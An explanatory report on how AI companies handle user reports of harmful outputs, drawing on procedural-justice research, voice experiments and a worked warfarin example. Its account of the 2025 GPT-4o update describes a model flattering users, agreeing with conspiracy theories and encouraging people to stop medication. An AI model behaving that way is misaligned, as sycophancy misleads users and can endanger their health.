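# Procedural justice and user reporting of harmful AI outputs

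## What happens when a user reports a harmful AI output?

Companies that run AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let people report answers, images and recommendations that seem harmful. A user might report a chatbot that encouraged someone to stop taking medication, or an image generator that made a sexual picture of a real person. Staff or software at the company then assess the report and decide whether to act, mostly out of the user's sight. Whether people report at all may depend on how fair this process seems to them. Researchers call the perceived fairness of a decision-making process procedural justice, and have studied it in courts, workplaces and police forces since the 1970s.

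An AI output is harmful if it hurts someone or plausibly could, though companies draw that line in different places. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites reports of outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful". OpenAI invites reports of content that may break its terms of use or the law. Those criteria are a poor fit for bad medical advice from ChatGPT itself, because terms of use mainly govern what users do. The French developer Mistral invites the widest range of reports in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, which also covers anything the user considers harmful.

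### Ratings, complaints, appeals and security disclosures

A report is a message in which a user tells the company that a particular output was harmful. A reporting channel is any way to send one, such as a button, a form, or an email address. Companies also receive several other kinds of messages that are easy to confuse with reports.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records approval or disapproval of an output without a reason, although in some products a thumbs-down also lets the user file a report. A customer complaint concerns the service, such as a wrong charge or a lost password, and goes to a support desk. An appeal contests a decision against the user's own account. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account before they can reach the appeal form (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*). If an appeal succeeds, the obvious remedy is to lift the ban, but a person reporting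 a harmful answer usually has no sanction to overturn.

Security disclosures come from researchers who report technical weaknesses, often for money. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products that let an attacker alter a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The program excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and other problems with what a model writes. Google sends people who find those problems to the ordinary feedback buttons, so a user who gets dangerous advice from Gemini would report it with a thumbs-down rather than to the program's reward panel.

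### Why companies want reports

Testing before release can miss problems. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but not explicitly to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but trials comparing the two versions on real users had gone well, and OpenAI released it.

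OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery partly to using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Users liked being flattered and rated those responses highly. Only written complaints established that ChatGPT was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. A company that collects millions of ratings but few reports can therefore know little about what harms its users, even if it knows a lot about what they like.

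Users posted the complaints that mattered here on social media, so the episode is evidence for the value of users' accounts in general, not of any company's reporting channel. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) think OpenAI was lucky because the flattery affected nearly everyone, and examples spread because they were funny and easy to produce. They contrast this with Reddit accounts of severe mental health crises after long exchanges with ChatGPT, which brought no comparably decisive response, though they grant that this problem was also harder to fix. If a failure affects only a small group and doesn't make an interesting post, the company may never learn of it unless someone reports it.

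Developers have means of detection besides user reports. OpenAI runs automated classifiers over activity on its services, and Anthropic uses detection models and filters. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic acknowledges that its tools produce both false positives and false negatives, and it asks users for feedback on them.

### From noticing the harm to sending the report

In a private conversation, the user is often the only person who has seen the output. Classifiers may have scanned it, but the user cannot tell whether they flagged it. Users may also be unsure whether an output is harmful. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people examining algorithms had similar doubts about the algorithms' behaviour, especially when they did not know how the system had treated others.

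A user who decides that an output is harmful must then find a way to report it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. They also designed a feedback tool with eBay and watched 13 eBay users try to report imagined problems. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons worked well for unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed serious, some participants ignored the buttons because they thought they were for voting, and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or reach customer support. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself. A study of 13 people acting out scenarios cannot show how common this confusion is, but it is plausible because several companies have put their reporting option behind the thumbs-down button.

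In ChatGPT, the user taps the thumbs-down under a message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. Anthropic's users can report issues with a thumbs-down button or by emailing its user safety team. In Gemini, the user clicks "Bad response" and may then choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Users report legal problems through a separate menu item and general problems through the help panel. Gemini users must sign in to give feedback, and those with a school account can rate a response but cannot add an explanation.

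Web forms are the other main way to report an output. OpenAI has one in addition to its buttons, and Mistral directs people to a seven-step form. OpenAI and Anthropic also have separate channels for reporting conversations that a user has published through a link. These reports are closer to flags, which are reports about another person's post on a social platform, because the person reporting may have had no part in the conversation.

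The user then chooses from a list of categories, which affects what they can easily complain about. Frik and colleagues found that the products' lists always covered the quality of an answer, such as its relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. They also found that participants mostly took the word "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and did not think of harassment or bullying.

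Companies differ widely in how much explanation they request. A Gemini user can stop after one click. OpenAI uses its *Report Content* form to request links to the content and any helpful detail, and asks people who believe the content is illegal to explain why and, if possible, name the law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. Mistral requires a category, a link, a description, the reasons for thinking the content illegal or in breach of its policies, a country, and the user's name and email address. It waives the contact details for reports of child sexual abuse material. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks people who write to it about a safety issue to include enough detail for staff to reproduce it. That can be hard because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time. Anthropic also reserves the right,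 after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

Users also give up some privacy when they report an output. Google attaches the associated conversation to the feedback, along with any files the user includes and personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Human reviewers may read this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and may use it for research and to train models, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the material. Mistral takes a worldwide right to access the reported input and output to improve its services. OpenAI promises to keep reports made through its web form confidential, but does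 not explain in its reporting instructions how much of the conversation is sent with a report made inside ChatGPT.

A user who wants to report what a chatbot told them about suicide has to hand over what they told the chatbot, which is a greater concern than sharing a conversation about a bad recipe. The outputs most worth reporting probably often appear in similarly sensitive conversations.

### Review, action and reply

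After a user submits a report, nearly everything happens inside the company. Google says that specially trained teams review feedback. Mistral promises that its team will review reports promptly. OpenAI combines automated tools with human review and aims to look at user reports as quickly as possible, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives a little more detail. Reviewers sometimes find a violation in a different category from the one the user picked, and then act on their own classification. If they find no violation of the law or of OpenAI's terms, they close the report without further action. None of the four companies explains in its reporting instructions how reviewers apply its policies to something the model wrote, or how similar reports were resolved, so users have little basis for judging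 whether the company treats similar cases consistently.

OpenAI's listed actions include warnings, account restrictions, limits on sharing and the removal of forum posts. Most of these suit cases where someone has misused the service. When the model has given a harmful answer to an ordinary question, the useful remedy is to change the model or its filters, but outsiders can rarely connect such a change to any one report. Runway, which makes image and video generators, is one exception where the user can see a result. Its *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* explains that users can choose "Offensive" and then "Send feedback and hide asset". This hides the picture but doesn't tell the user whether the system will produce another like it.

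A company can send two kinds of reply: an acknowledgement that the report arrived, and an outcome notice that tells the user what the company decided and why. OpenAI tells users of its web form to expect an acknowledgement. On the same form, it promises to notify the "content owner" if it takes action over a policy violation. In a private chat, the only obvious owner may be the person who complained. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it will tell users whether it has acted on their reports, "as appropriate". Mistral says it "may" share relevant information about any action. Anthropic and Google do not promise individual replies in their reporting instructions.

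Companies can fall short of even these promises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, received only one reply to the 20 reports it describes in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. Separating a report from the user's identity before anyone studies it, as Anthropic does with ratings, protects the user's privacy but probably makes it harder to send a personal reply.

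### A fair process and a favourable outcome

Suppose two people report that a chatbot gave them a dangerous diet plan. The first hears nothing and cannot see how the company handles the report, but engineers read it and correct the model. The second promptly receives an honest explanation of why the company has decided not to change the model. Many people would call the second user's treatment fair, even though only the first user got the outcome they wanted. The perceived fairness of the process is called procedural justice, and the perceived fairness of the outcome is called distributive justice. A person can rate a company high on one and low on the other.

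Reporting systems outside AI also separate responding to people from learning from their reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from patterns in the complaints. American health agencies instead look for unusual frequencies across many reports of vaccine side effects, and have discovered real side effects that way. AI companies have good reason to prefer the health agencies' approach, because a hundred similar odd answers are better evidence of a fault in a system than one. Under that approach, a user who gets no reply could conclude that nobody had listened, even if the report contributed to a real improvement.

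Several participants in the study by Frik and colleagues took a brief thank-you message as a sign that the company would take their feedback seriously, although such a message contains no information about the review. Others doubted that anyone would read what they wrote. Neither group had seen how the company handles reports, and real users usually haven't either when they decide whether to file one.

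Are people more willing to report harmful AI outputs when the company is open about how it reviews reports, applies the same standards to everyone and gives them a say? How much can we learn about this from evidence on workplaces, policing and social media, when AI companies differ in who reviews a report, what they can fix and what they tell the person who sent it?

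## Which rules make a procedure seem fair?

Transparency, consistency and having a say are among the rules of fair procedure that psychologists drew up while studying pay, promotions and court cases. The American psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out the best-known list in 1980, in a critique of equity theory, then the leading account of how people judge fairness.

According to equity theory, people compare what they get out of a job, such as pay, with what they put in, such as effort and experience. They check whether the ratio matches someone else's. *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (Adams, 1963) develops the theory mainly for wages. A worker has cause to complain if a colleague earns twice as much for the same work, but not if the colleague does twice the work.

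Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, objected that the theory covered only the final distribution of rewards and neglected the procedure behind it. Suppose two equally good employees get the same raise, one after a careful appraisal and the other after a manager draws names from a hat. Their ratios of reward to contribution match, so both raises are fair under equity theory, but most people would object to the random draw. Leventhal also objected that equity theory made merit the only standard of a fair outcome, when people sometimes prefer equal shares or help for whoever needs it most.

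### Leventhal's six rules

Leventhal proposed that people judge a procedure by six rules, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, and Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, define in similar terms:

- Consistency: the procedure works the same way for different people and at different times.
- Bias suppression: the decision-makers do not favour anyone and have no stake in the result.
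- Accuracy: the decision-makers collect correct information and use it to reach a sound decision.
- Correctability: someone can reverse a mistaken decision, for example on appeal.
- Representativeness: the procedure takes account of the views of the people it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure meets accepted moral standards, which rule out deception and bribery, for example.

The rules overlap. SIOP's *Organizational Justice Perceptions* (2024), a set of teaching notes from a professional society for workplace psychologists, gives the example of a woman at a temp agency who offers a job to a less qualified relative. The notes treat this as a breach of consistency because she bent the rules, but it is just as clearly bias.

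Leventhal also divided procedures into seven parts: choosing the decision-makers, setting the ground rules, gathering information, arranging who decides and how, hearing appeals, guarding against abuses of power, and changing the procedure when it works badly. People can apply the rules to any of these parts, so a procedure may be fair at one point and unfair at another. Google, for instance, lets most Gemini users explain a bad rating, but not people with school accounts. Google therefore gathers information inconsistently, even if its reviewers apply the same standard to every report.

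### Which rules matter most

Leventhal thought that people weight each of the six rules according to the situation and may ignore some altogether. He also thought that the fairness of the outcome usually matters more than the fairness of the procedure.

Early studies supported the idea that some rules matter more than others. Tyler describes four in which consistency mattered most. In one of them, participants cared more about consistency between people than consistency over time. They stressed bias suppression and representativeness in formal settings and ethicality in cooperative ones, while consistency and accuracy mattered in both.

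Tyler then studied real encounters with officials, using a 1984 telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents. He analysed the answers of 652 who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance for people to state their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and bias. The criteria people used to judge fairness varied with the kind of encounter but not with the kind of person.

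Consistency is missing from the seven, probably because people who deal with the police rarely know how officers treated anyone else. Users who report AI outputs also rarely know how other users' reports were handled, so they too may give consistency little weight, even if they approve of it in principle.

Tyler left out 81 Chicago residents whose contact was too slight to analyse. Among them were callers who had reported suspicious behaviour but did not know what the police had done about it, and these callers were the most similar to users who report harmful AI outputs. The findings therefore describe people who dealt with an official in person, and may not hold for someone who submits a form and hears nothing.

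Following one rule can also mean breaking another. A judge who fits each sentence to the offender's prospects of rehabilitation may make better decisions, but will give different sentences for the same crime. An AI company faces a similar choice between giving its reviewers a fixed checklist, which makes them consistent, and letting them consider each user's circumstances.

The overall fairness of a procedure seems to matter more when the outcome is bad. SIOP describes a survey of 147 factory workers who were about to lose their jobs. The fairness of the layoff procedure affected their opinion of the company more when they had little severance pay or other support to fall back on. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue more generally in *An integrative framework* that researchers need to study procedures and outcomes together to understand their effects. If the same pattern holds for reporting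 channels, a fair procedure would matter most to users whose reports a company rejects.

### Representativeness and voice

Representativeness is the vaguest of the six rules. Tyler points out that Leventhal left it unclear whether the people affected should only be heard or should also share in the decision. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had already separated the two in 1975, in research on legal disputes. They distinguished process control, which is control over presenting one's evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is control over the verdict. Disputants were willing to give up decision control as long as they kept process control.

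People judge a procedure fairer when they can express their view, even if someone else makes the decision. Researchers call this the voice effect. Colquitt and colleagues count it among the most replicated findings in the field, though experiments have found limits to it.

SIOP's notes leave representativeness out of their list because it overlaps with voice. That is reasonable for a decision about one employee's raise, but less so when a company decides how its chatbot should answer medical questions, because that decision affects many patients who will never file a report. A text box gives voice to the person who fills it in, but to satisfy representativeness, the company would also have to find out what other patients think.

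People may also see voice as separate from the rest of procedural justice. In *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010) surveyed public-sector workers, looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer alike, and found some evidence that the questions about voice formed their own group. If so, a company could improve its score on voice without changing what users think of its accuracy or impartiality.

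### Where transparency came from

A company could follow all six of Leventhal's rules and still tell users nothing about how it reviews reports. Transparency entered the research separately, through work on how employers explain their decisions. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who were studying recruitment, argued that people also judge how an organisation treats them while it carries out a procedure. They called fair treatment of this kind interactional justice, which meant showing respect and giving honest reasons.

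Colquitt recounts in *Organizational Justice* that Jerald Greenberg later split the idea into interpersonal justice, which covers politeness and respect, and informational justice, which covers the honesty and adequacy of explanations. Informational justice is the closest concept in this research to transparency.

Greenberg found in 1990 that explanations can affect behaviour. A company cut pay for about ten weeks at two factories. Managers gave a full, apologetic explanation at one and a brief one at the other, while a third factory kept its normal pay. Theft rose most where the explanation was brief, and returned to normal when pay did. The fuller explanation was also more sympathetic, so the experiment cannot show whether information or sympathy explains the difference in theft.

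In 2001 Jason Colquitt published a questionnaire that measures four kinds of justice separately: distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational. Its procedural questions cover voice and most of Leventhal's rules. Its informational questions cover whether the decision-maker was candid and explained the procedure well and in good time. Colquitt tested the questionnaire at a university and in a workplace, and a model with four kinds of justice fitted the answers better than models with fewer.

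The parts are still closely related. Colquitt notes that scores for procedural and informational justice tend to correlate at 0.6 to 0.7, so they share a third to a half of their variation. Some overlap makes sense because explanations give people the information they need to judge the rest of the procedure. A user who learns nothing about a review cannot tell whether the reviewer was careful or biased.

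Informational justice is narrower than transparency in that questionnaires usually measure it by people's views of the explanations they received for a decision in their own case. Someone considering a first report to an AI company has received no such explanation and can go only by what the company publishes or what other people say about it.

Colquitt (2015) found that surveys explained more of people's reactions when they asked whether decision-makers broke the rules as well as whether they followed them. The paper expected broken rules to matter most for outcomes involving vigilance and safety, and a field study supported many of its predictions. Surveys about reporting harmful AI outputs should therefore probably ask about both.

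### What the shorter lists leave out

Researchers who applied these ideas to software and online platforms used fewer criteria. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) studied people who used an algorithm to divide goods, focusing on transparency and control over the outcome. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) compared ways to appeal a social media platform's decisions. Appeals give users both voice and a chance of correction. A later experiment on flagging harmful posts measured transparency, consistency and voice.

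Experimenters have good reason to shorten the list of rules, because users can see whether a company gave them a reason or a text box but seldom see whether the reviewer got the facts right. However, a list of transparency, consistency and voice omits bias suppression, accuracy and correctability. All three omitted rules affected perceived fairness in Tyler's Chicago interviews, where consistency was not among the seven influences.

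People also notice when authorities break the omitted rules. Chory, who studies fairness in university teaching, reports that bias was the procedural failing students most often saw in their instructors, followed by inaccurate assessment and unreasonable workloads. Students have a much closer relationship with their instructors than users have with an AI company, but in both cases the more powerful party judges what the other has submitted.

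A list of fairness rules can include transparency and voice without dropping the other rules. In *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation*, Dolan, Tsuchiya and colleagues take six criteria from legal research: transparency, voice, consistency, accuracy, impartiality and reversibility. Impartiality is close to Leventhal's bias suppression, and reversibility is close to his correctability. Even Tyler's four criteria in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (voice, neutrality, trust and respect) allow for complaints about bias.

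### A report of dangerous medical advice

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and later in the conversation asks what to take for a sore back. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen and says it is safe. Her pharmacist warns her that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and she reports the answer to the company. Leventhal's rules and transparency would apply to her report as follows.

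| Rule | The company follows it | The company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Reviewers reach the same decision when another patient reports the same advice. | A doctor reads reports from paying customers, while hers goes to a junior reviewer. |
| Bias suppression | Someone with no stake in the chatbot's medical features decides. | The manager who has to launch those features on time decides. |
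| Accuracy | A reviewer with medical knowledge reads the whole conversation. | The reviewer reads only the last answer, which looks harmless without the mention of warfarin. |
| Correctability | She can send in the pharmacist's warning and ask for a second review. | The company closes the report and accepts no reply. |
| Representativeness | She can explain the danger, and the company consults patients and pharmacists about its policy on medical answers. | She can only pick a category from a list, and the company consults nobody. |
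| Ethicality | The company uses her medical details only for purposes she has agreed to. | The company secretly uses them for advertising. |
| Transparency | The company publishes how it reviews reports, and tells her what it decided and why. | She gets an automatic thank-you message and nothing more. |

Suppose the company does well on transparency, consistency and voice. It publishes its review procedure, handles every report about painkillers the same way, and gives her space to describe the problem. Two days later she receives an honest notice of the outcome. The reviewer read her explanation, compared the reported answer with the company's guidance on over-the-counter medicines, and concluded that ibuprofen is an acceptable suggestion for back pain. Under the published procedure, reviewers assess the reported answer without reading the rest of the conversation.

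The decision is wrong, and the next patient on warfarin may get the same advice. Consistency makes this worse because every reviewer repeats the mistake. Transparency helps a little, since a pharmacist who saw the notice could spot what the reviewer missed. But if the company accepts no appeals, the woman can't use that knowledge to get the decision changed.

A procedure can also be open and still be biased. The company might announce that the team behind its medical features also reviews complaints about them. Users would then know about the conflict of interest, but the team would still have a reason to find its own work acceptable.

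### Seeming fair and being fair

Many users would probably call this company's procedure fair, at least until they learned about the mistake. Leventhal's rules describe what people perceive as fair, and critics can object that people may be wrong. Researchers in the field accept that the rules describe perceptions, and Colquitt and colleagues explain that studies of organisations treat an act as just if most people see it as just.

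Self-interest affects these perceptions. Kravitz, Stone-Romero and Ryer asked students about a procedure for student appeals. The students thought the procedure followed the justice rules more closely when the outcome seemed more favourable to the student who appealed. Users may likewise give a company too much credit for its procedure when their report leads to a visible fix, and too little when their report fails.

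SIOP's notes also acknowledge the danger that employers could use this research to make people think their treatment was fair when it wasn't. An AI company could do the same by writing warmer outcome notices without changing how it reviews reports.

Colquitt and colleagues describe research on justice rules as linking objective features of decision-making to people's perceptions of fairness. An outsider can check those features without asking anyone how they feel. For example, an auditor could find out whether a company allows appeals, whether its reviewers have a stake in the result, and whether two reviewers reach the same decision on the same report. English law similarly requires public decision-makers to be free from bias and to give people a fair hearing, and a claimant's satisfaction does not excuse a breach.

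There is also evidence that people value fairness for its own sake. *An Overview of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano and Rupp, 2003) reviews experiments in which participants gave up money to punish people who had earlier divided resources unfairly. They did so even though they did not know who those people were, would never deal with them again, and knew that their choice would stay secret. People with such preferences presumably want a procedure that follows the rules, and would feel cheated by one that only appeared to.

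Still, widespread agreement cannot settle how much accuracy to give up for consistency, or whether a procedure that most people accept treats a minority badly. Voice is especially open to abuse. According to SIOP's notes, a chance to comment can make a procedure seem fairer even when the comments don't affect the outcome, so a company might improve its reputation for fairness by adding a text box without reading what users submit.

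## What does having a say change, and when does it backfire?

People may value having a say for its own sake or only as a way to influence the decision. If they only want influence, they should stop caring about the chance to speak once they learn that it has no effect. A text box that nobody reads can therefore improve a company's reputation only if people value speaking itself. Psychologists have tried to separate these two motives since the 1970s, and people who speak and still lose should react differently depending on which motive they have.

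### Process control and decision control

*A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories* (Greenberg, 1987) explains how Thibaut and Walker classified procedures by who held process control and who held decision control. In arbitration, the disputants present their cases and a third party decides. In mediation, the third party runs the process, but the disputants decide whether to settle. In what they called an autocratic procedure, the third party controls both. Reporting an AI output resembles arbitration if the user can explain the harm and supply evidence, but it is closer to the autocratic procedure if the user can only pick a category from a list.

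Thibaut and Walker mainly wanted to compare two legal systems. American and British courts use an adversary system, in which the judge controls the verdict but the disputants choose their lawyers and present their evidence. In the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, the judge also collects and presents the evidence. Thibaut and Walker predicted that litigants and neutral onlookers would both prefer the adversary system and would more readily accept its verdicts. Many experiments with simulated trials supported these predictions.

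Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe an experiment that Stephen LaTour published in 1978. Ninety-nine male students each played the president of a company on trial. Some chose their own lawyer, who argued against the other side's lawyer, while the rest had to rely on one lawyer whom the court picked to represent both sides. LaTour also varied the verdict. Students who lost were more satisfied with the trial, and even with the verdict, if they had chosen their own lawyer. But these students had gained an advocate as well as a chance to be heard, so the experiment does not isolate the value of being heard.

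Thibaut and Walker explained such results by proposing that people want to control the evidence because it affects the verdict. Researchers call this the instrumental account.

### Speaking before and after the decision

The psychologist Robert Folger introduced the term "voice" to this research in *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977). The economist Albert Hirschman had used it in 1970 to describe customers complaining to a company instead of taking their business elsewhere. Folger's experiment grew out of a 1975 dissertation, and the equity theorist Stacy Adams chaired the dissertation committee (Folger's CV, 2025).

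Folger studied distributive and procedural justice together in one experiment. Some participants could give their opinion about their rewards to the person who set them, and others could not. The rewards either stayed unfairly low or improved over time. Folger wanted to know how voice and improvement together affected people's sense of inequity, which Adams had explained by rewards and contributions alone. Later researchers also cite the experiment to warn that people who speak may expect to influence the decision, and may resent one that disappoints them.

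Folger's participants spoke while the decision-maker could still respond, so they could have valued voice for its influence. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley removed that possibility for some participants in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal, and divided them into three conditions:

- No voice: the experimenter set the goal without asking for their opinion.
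- Voice before the decision: they gave their opinion, and then the experimenter set the goal.
- Voice after the decision: the experimenter set the goal first, and then let them give their opinion.

The researchers also gave each student either relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none. They then measured how fair the students thought the procedure and the goal were, and how much control the students felt they had.

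Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still higher than those who never spoke. Relevant information also raised the ratings, which fits the research on explanations and informational justice.

On a purely instrumental account, people value voice only because it can change the decision, so speaking after the goal is set should be worth no more than staying silent. The higher ratings for speaking afterward therefore suggest that people get something else from voice. The gap between speaking before and speaking after suggests that they also care about influence.

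Some students may still have hoped to change the goal, which would fit the instrumental account. Lind, Kanfer and Earley checked whether feelings of control explained the benefit of voice, and found that they explained only part of it. The students might also have hoped to influence some later decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld think such hopes are unlikely to explain much in laboratory experiments, because participants rarely expect to deal with the experimenter again.

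Experiments with real money have produced similar results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, cites a 2005 study in which players accepted low offers more often when they could express themselves after the proposer had decided. Accepting meant giving up the chance to punish a stingy proposer, so their behaviour is harder to dismiss as politeness on a questionnaire.

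### Better results or a sign of respect

Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a longer-term version of the instrumental account, in which people use a procedure to predict how an organisation will treat them in future. Someone who can give an opinion expects to win more often, and someone who sees consistent decisions can predict the next one, so a single bad result matters less to them.

Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in 1988, the group-value theory. People care about their standing in groups they belong to, and the way an authority treats them is evidence of that standing. A judge who listens to a defendant shows that the defendant is a full member of the community whose views deserve attention. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), a fair procedure reassures people that the group will not exclude them or give them second-class status. Tyler and Smith (1995), in *Social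 Justice and Social Movements*, trace the disagreement to two broader views of why people care about justice, one based on personal gain and the other on identity.

Group-value theory explains why people might appreciate being heard even after a decision, since an authority can show respect at any time. It also explains why they would accept a loss more easily after a respectful hearing. Tyler tested the theory in a 1989 field study of reactions to legal authorities. Judgements of procedural fairness correlated strongly with three features of people's relationship with the authority: trust in its motives, its neutrality, and standing, which means being treated as someone with rights and dignity.

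Such correlations are weaker support than they seem, because a neutral, trustworthy official is also more likely to give people what they deserve. Someone interested only in results would therefore value the same features. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports two studies designed to separate the explanations. In the first, Salvadorans judged their government and a procedure for seeking redress when someone had violated their rights. Trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness partly through the results people expected and partly through what the treatment implied about their relationship with the authority. The second study examined the same model among US residents.

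Kleine and colleagues tested more directly whether voice works because it raises hopes of a better result. Each group had two workers and a decision-maker. One worker counted zeros on 12 screens and earned three times as much per screen as the other, who counted zeros on only 4. Together the workers produced 2,000 units of experimental money, worth €10. The decision-maker, who received a flat fee, had to divide this money between them "in a fair way".

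In one condition, the harder-working participant could tell the decision-maker what split would be fair. In another, this worker could also write a message of up to 800 characters. In the third, nobody could say anything. The worker then unexpectedly received another 1,000 units and could give some to the decision-maker. Before learning how the decision-maker had split the original money, the worker had to choose how much to give for each of the 21 possible splits.

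| Average for the harder-working participants | No voice | Could propose a split | Could propose a split and write a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the decision-maker (units) | 103 | 210 | 181 |
| Gift from women | 107 | 282 | 232 |
| Gift from men | 100 | 107 | 104 |
| Expected share of the 2,000 units | 1,334 | 1,228 | 1,230 |
| Felt influence on the decision (0 to 10) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
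| Fairness of the procedure (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

Voice nearly doubled the gifts, even though the workers who had it did not expect a larger share of the money. They also gave more than workers without voice when they imagined receiving less than half, although the difference was no longer statistically significant when they imagined less than a quarter. These results are hard to explain if people value voice only because they expect to profit from it. But the workers with voice felt they had influenced the decision, and Kleine and colleagues accept that people may value a chance to affect a result without being confident of success.

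The written message did not increase gifts further. If that holds elsewhere, a short form could produce as much goodwill as a long one. However, only the group with the longer message rated the procedure as significantly fairer overall than the silent group did.

When Kleine and colleagues repeated the experiment with the gift going to a charity, voice had no effect on generosity. So the workers seem to have been rewarding the person who had listened to them, rather than just acting on a better mood. But voice did not raise fairness ratings in this version either, so its effect on ratings is less certain than its effect on gifts.

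The experiment has two other weaknesses. First, it had only 88 harder-working participants across the three conditions, and women accounted for almost the whole effect, which the researchers had not predicted. Second, the other worker never had a chance to speak, so some of the gifts may have been thanks for a privilege. A company could not reproduce that privilege by giving every user the same form.

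Most researchers no longer treat the two explanations as rivals. Bobocel and Brockner (2024), in *Application of Justice Theory to Address Social Issues*, list several compatible reasons why employees value fairness. Fairness gives them a sense of control over results, shows them that the group values them, reduces uncertainty and satisfies their moral beliefs.

For AI companies, the relative strength of these reasons matters more than which came first. Employees and citizens belong to the groups whose authorities judge them, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care about their standing with its developer. If so, the respect shown by listening to them would matter less, and they would have more reason to ask whether their report changed anything.

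### When voice makes things worse

Having a say can make a process seem less fair when people think the decision-maker has ignored them, which researchers call the frustration effect. A worker who makes a suggestion and sees no change might assume the manager had good reasons. After five ignored suggestions, the same worker may decide the consultation is a sham and resent it more than an order given without discussion.

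The effect does not appear every time someone speaks and loses. LaTour's losing defendants, for example, did not dislike the adversary system. One condition seems to be that voice raises people's expectations. Kleine and colleagues describe a 2012 ultimatum-game experiment by Qiyan Ong and others. Players who gave their opinion to the experimenter were then willing to accept less money, while those who gave it to the proposer, who could act on it, demanded more. Speaking to the experimenter, who had no power over the offer, seems to have brought relief, while speaking to the proposer seems to have raised expectations that the proposer could then disappoint.

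The evidence from these games is mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Frederick Rankin, players who could make requests rejected more offers overall, though they were less likely to reject an offer of a given size.

The decision-maker's motives also matter. A proposer in the ultimatum game keeps whatever the other player doesn't get, so ignoring a request is profitable. In 2013, Brice Corgnet and Roberto Hernán-González studied a similar conflict between a principal and an agent who could suggest what the principal should do. Agents responded kindly when the principal followed their suggestions and unkindly otherwise. Kleine and colleagues found no such backlash against a decision-maker who had nothing to gain from either split.

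In a 1979 experiment by Folger and three colleagues, having a say could increase participants' resentment when they learned that a peer also thought the result was unfair. Without that support, people can tell themselves that the decision-maker knew better. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) later reviewed conflicting findings that had led some researchers to question how much having a say contributes to fairness.

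An AI company is more like the proposer than a judge on a flat fee, because it pays for any repair and may face bad publicity or legal claims if it admits a fault. Users can also compare experiences online and find that hundreds of others reported the same answer. Under these conditions, inviting reports and visibly doing nothing could hurt the company's reputation more than having no reporting channel. Someone who reports once and never sees the problem again has little reason to feel ignored, so the danger is probably greatest among people who report often, who are the most likely to see a fault return after they have described it.

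### Why procedure matters more after a bad result

The survey of factory workers who were about to lose their jobs is one of many studies in which a fair procedure made the most difference to people who got a bad result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples, including litigants, employees, job applicants and students. People who got a good result were mostly content whether or not the procedure was fair, but those who got a bad one reacted much more negatively if the procedure was also unfair.

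One of the studies followed a manufacturing plant that had frozen pay for a year. Some employees attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had considered their concerns, applied the freeze impartially and explained the facts openly. Employees who suffered greater hardship from the freeze trusted management less, but only if they had not attended the workshops.

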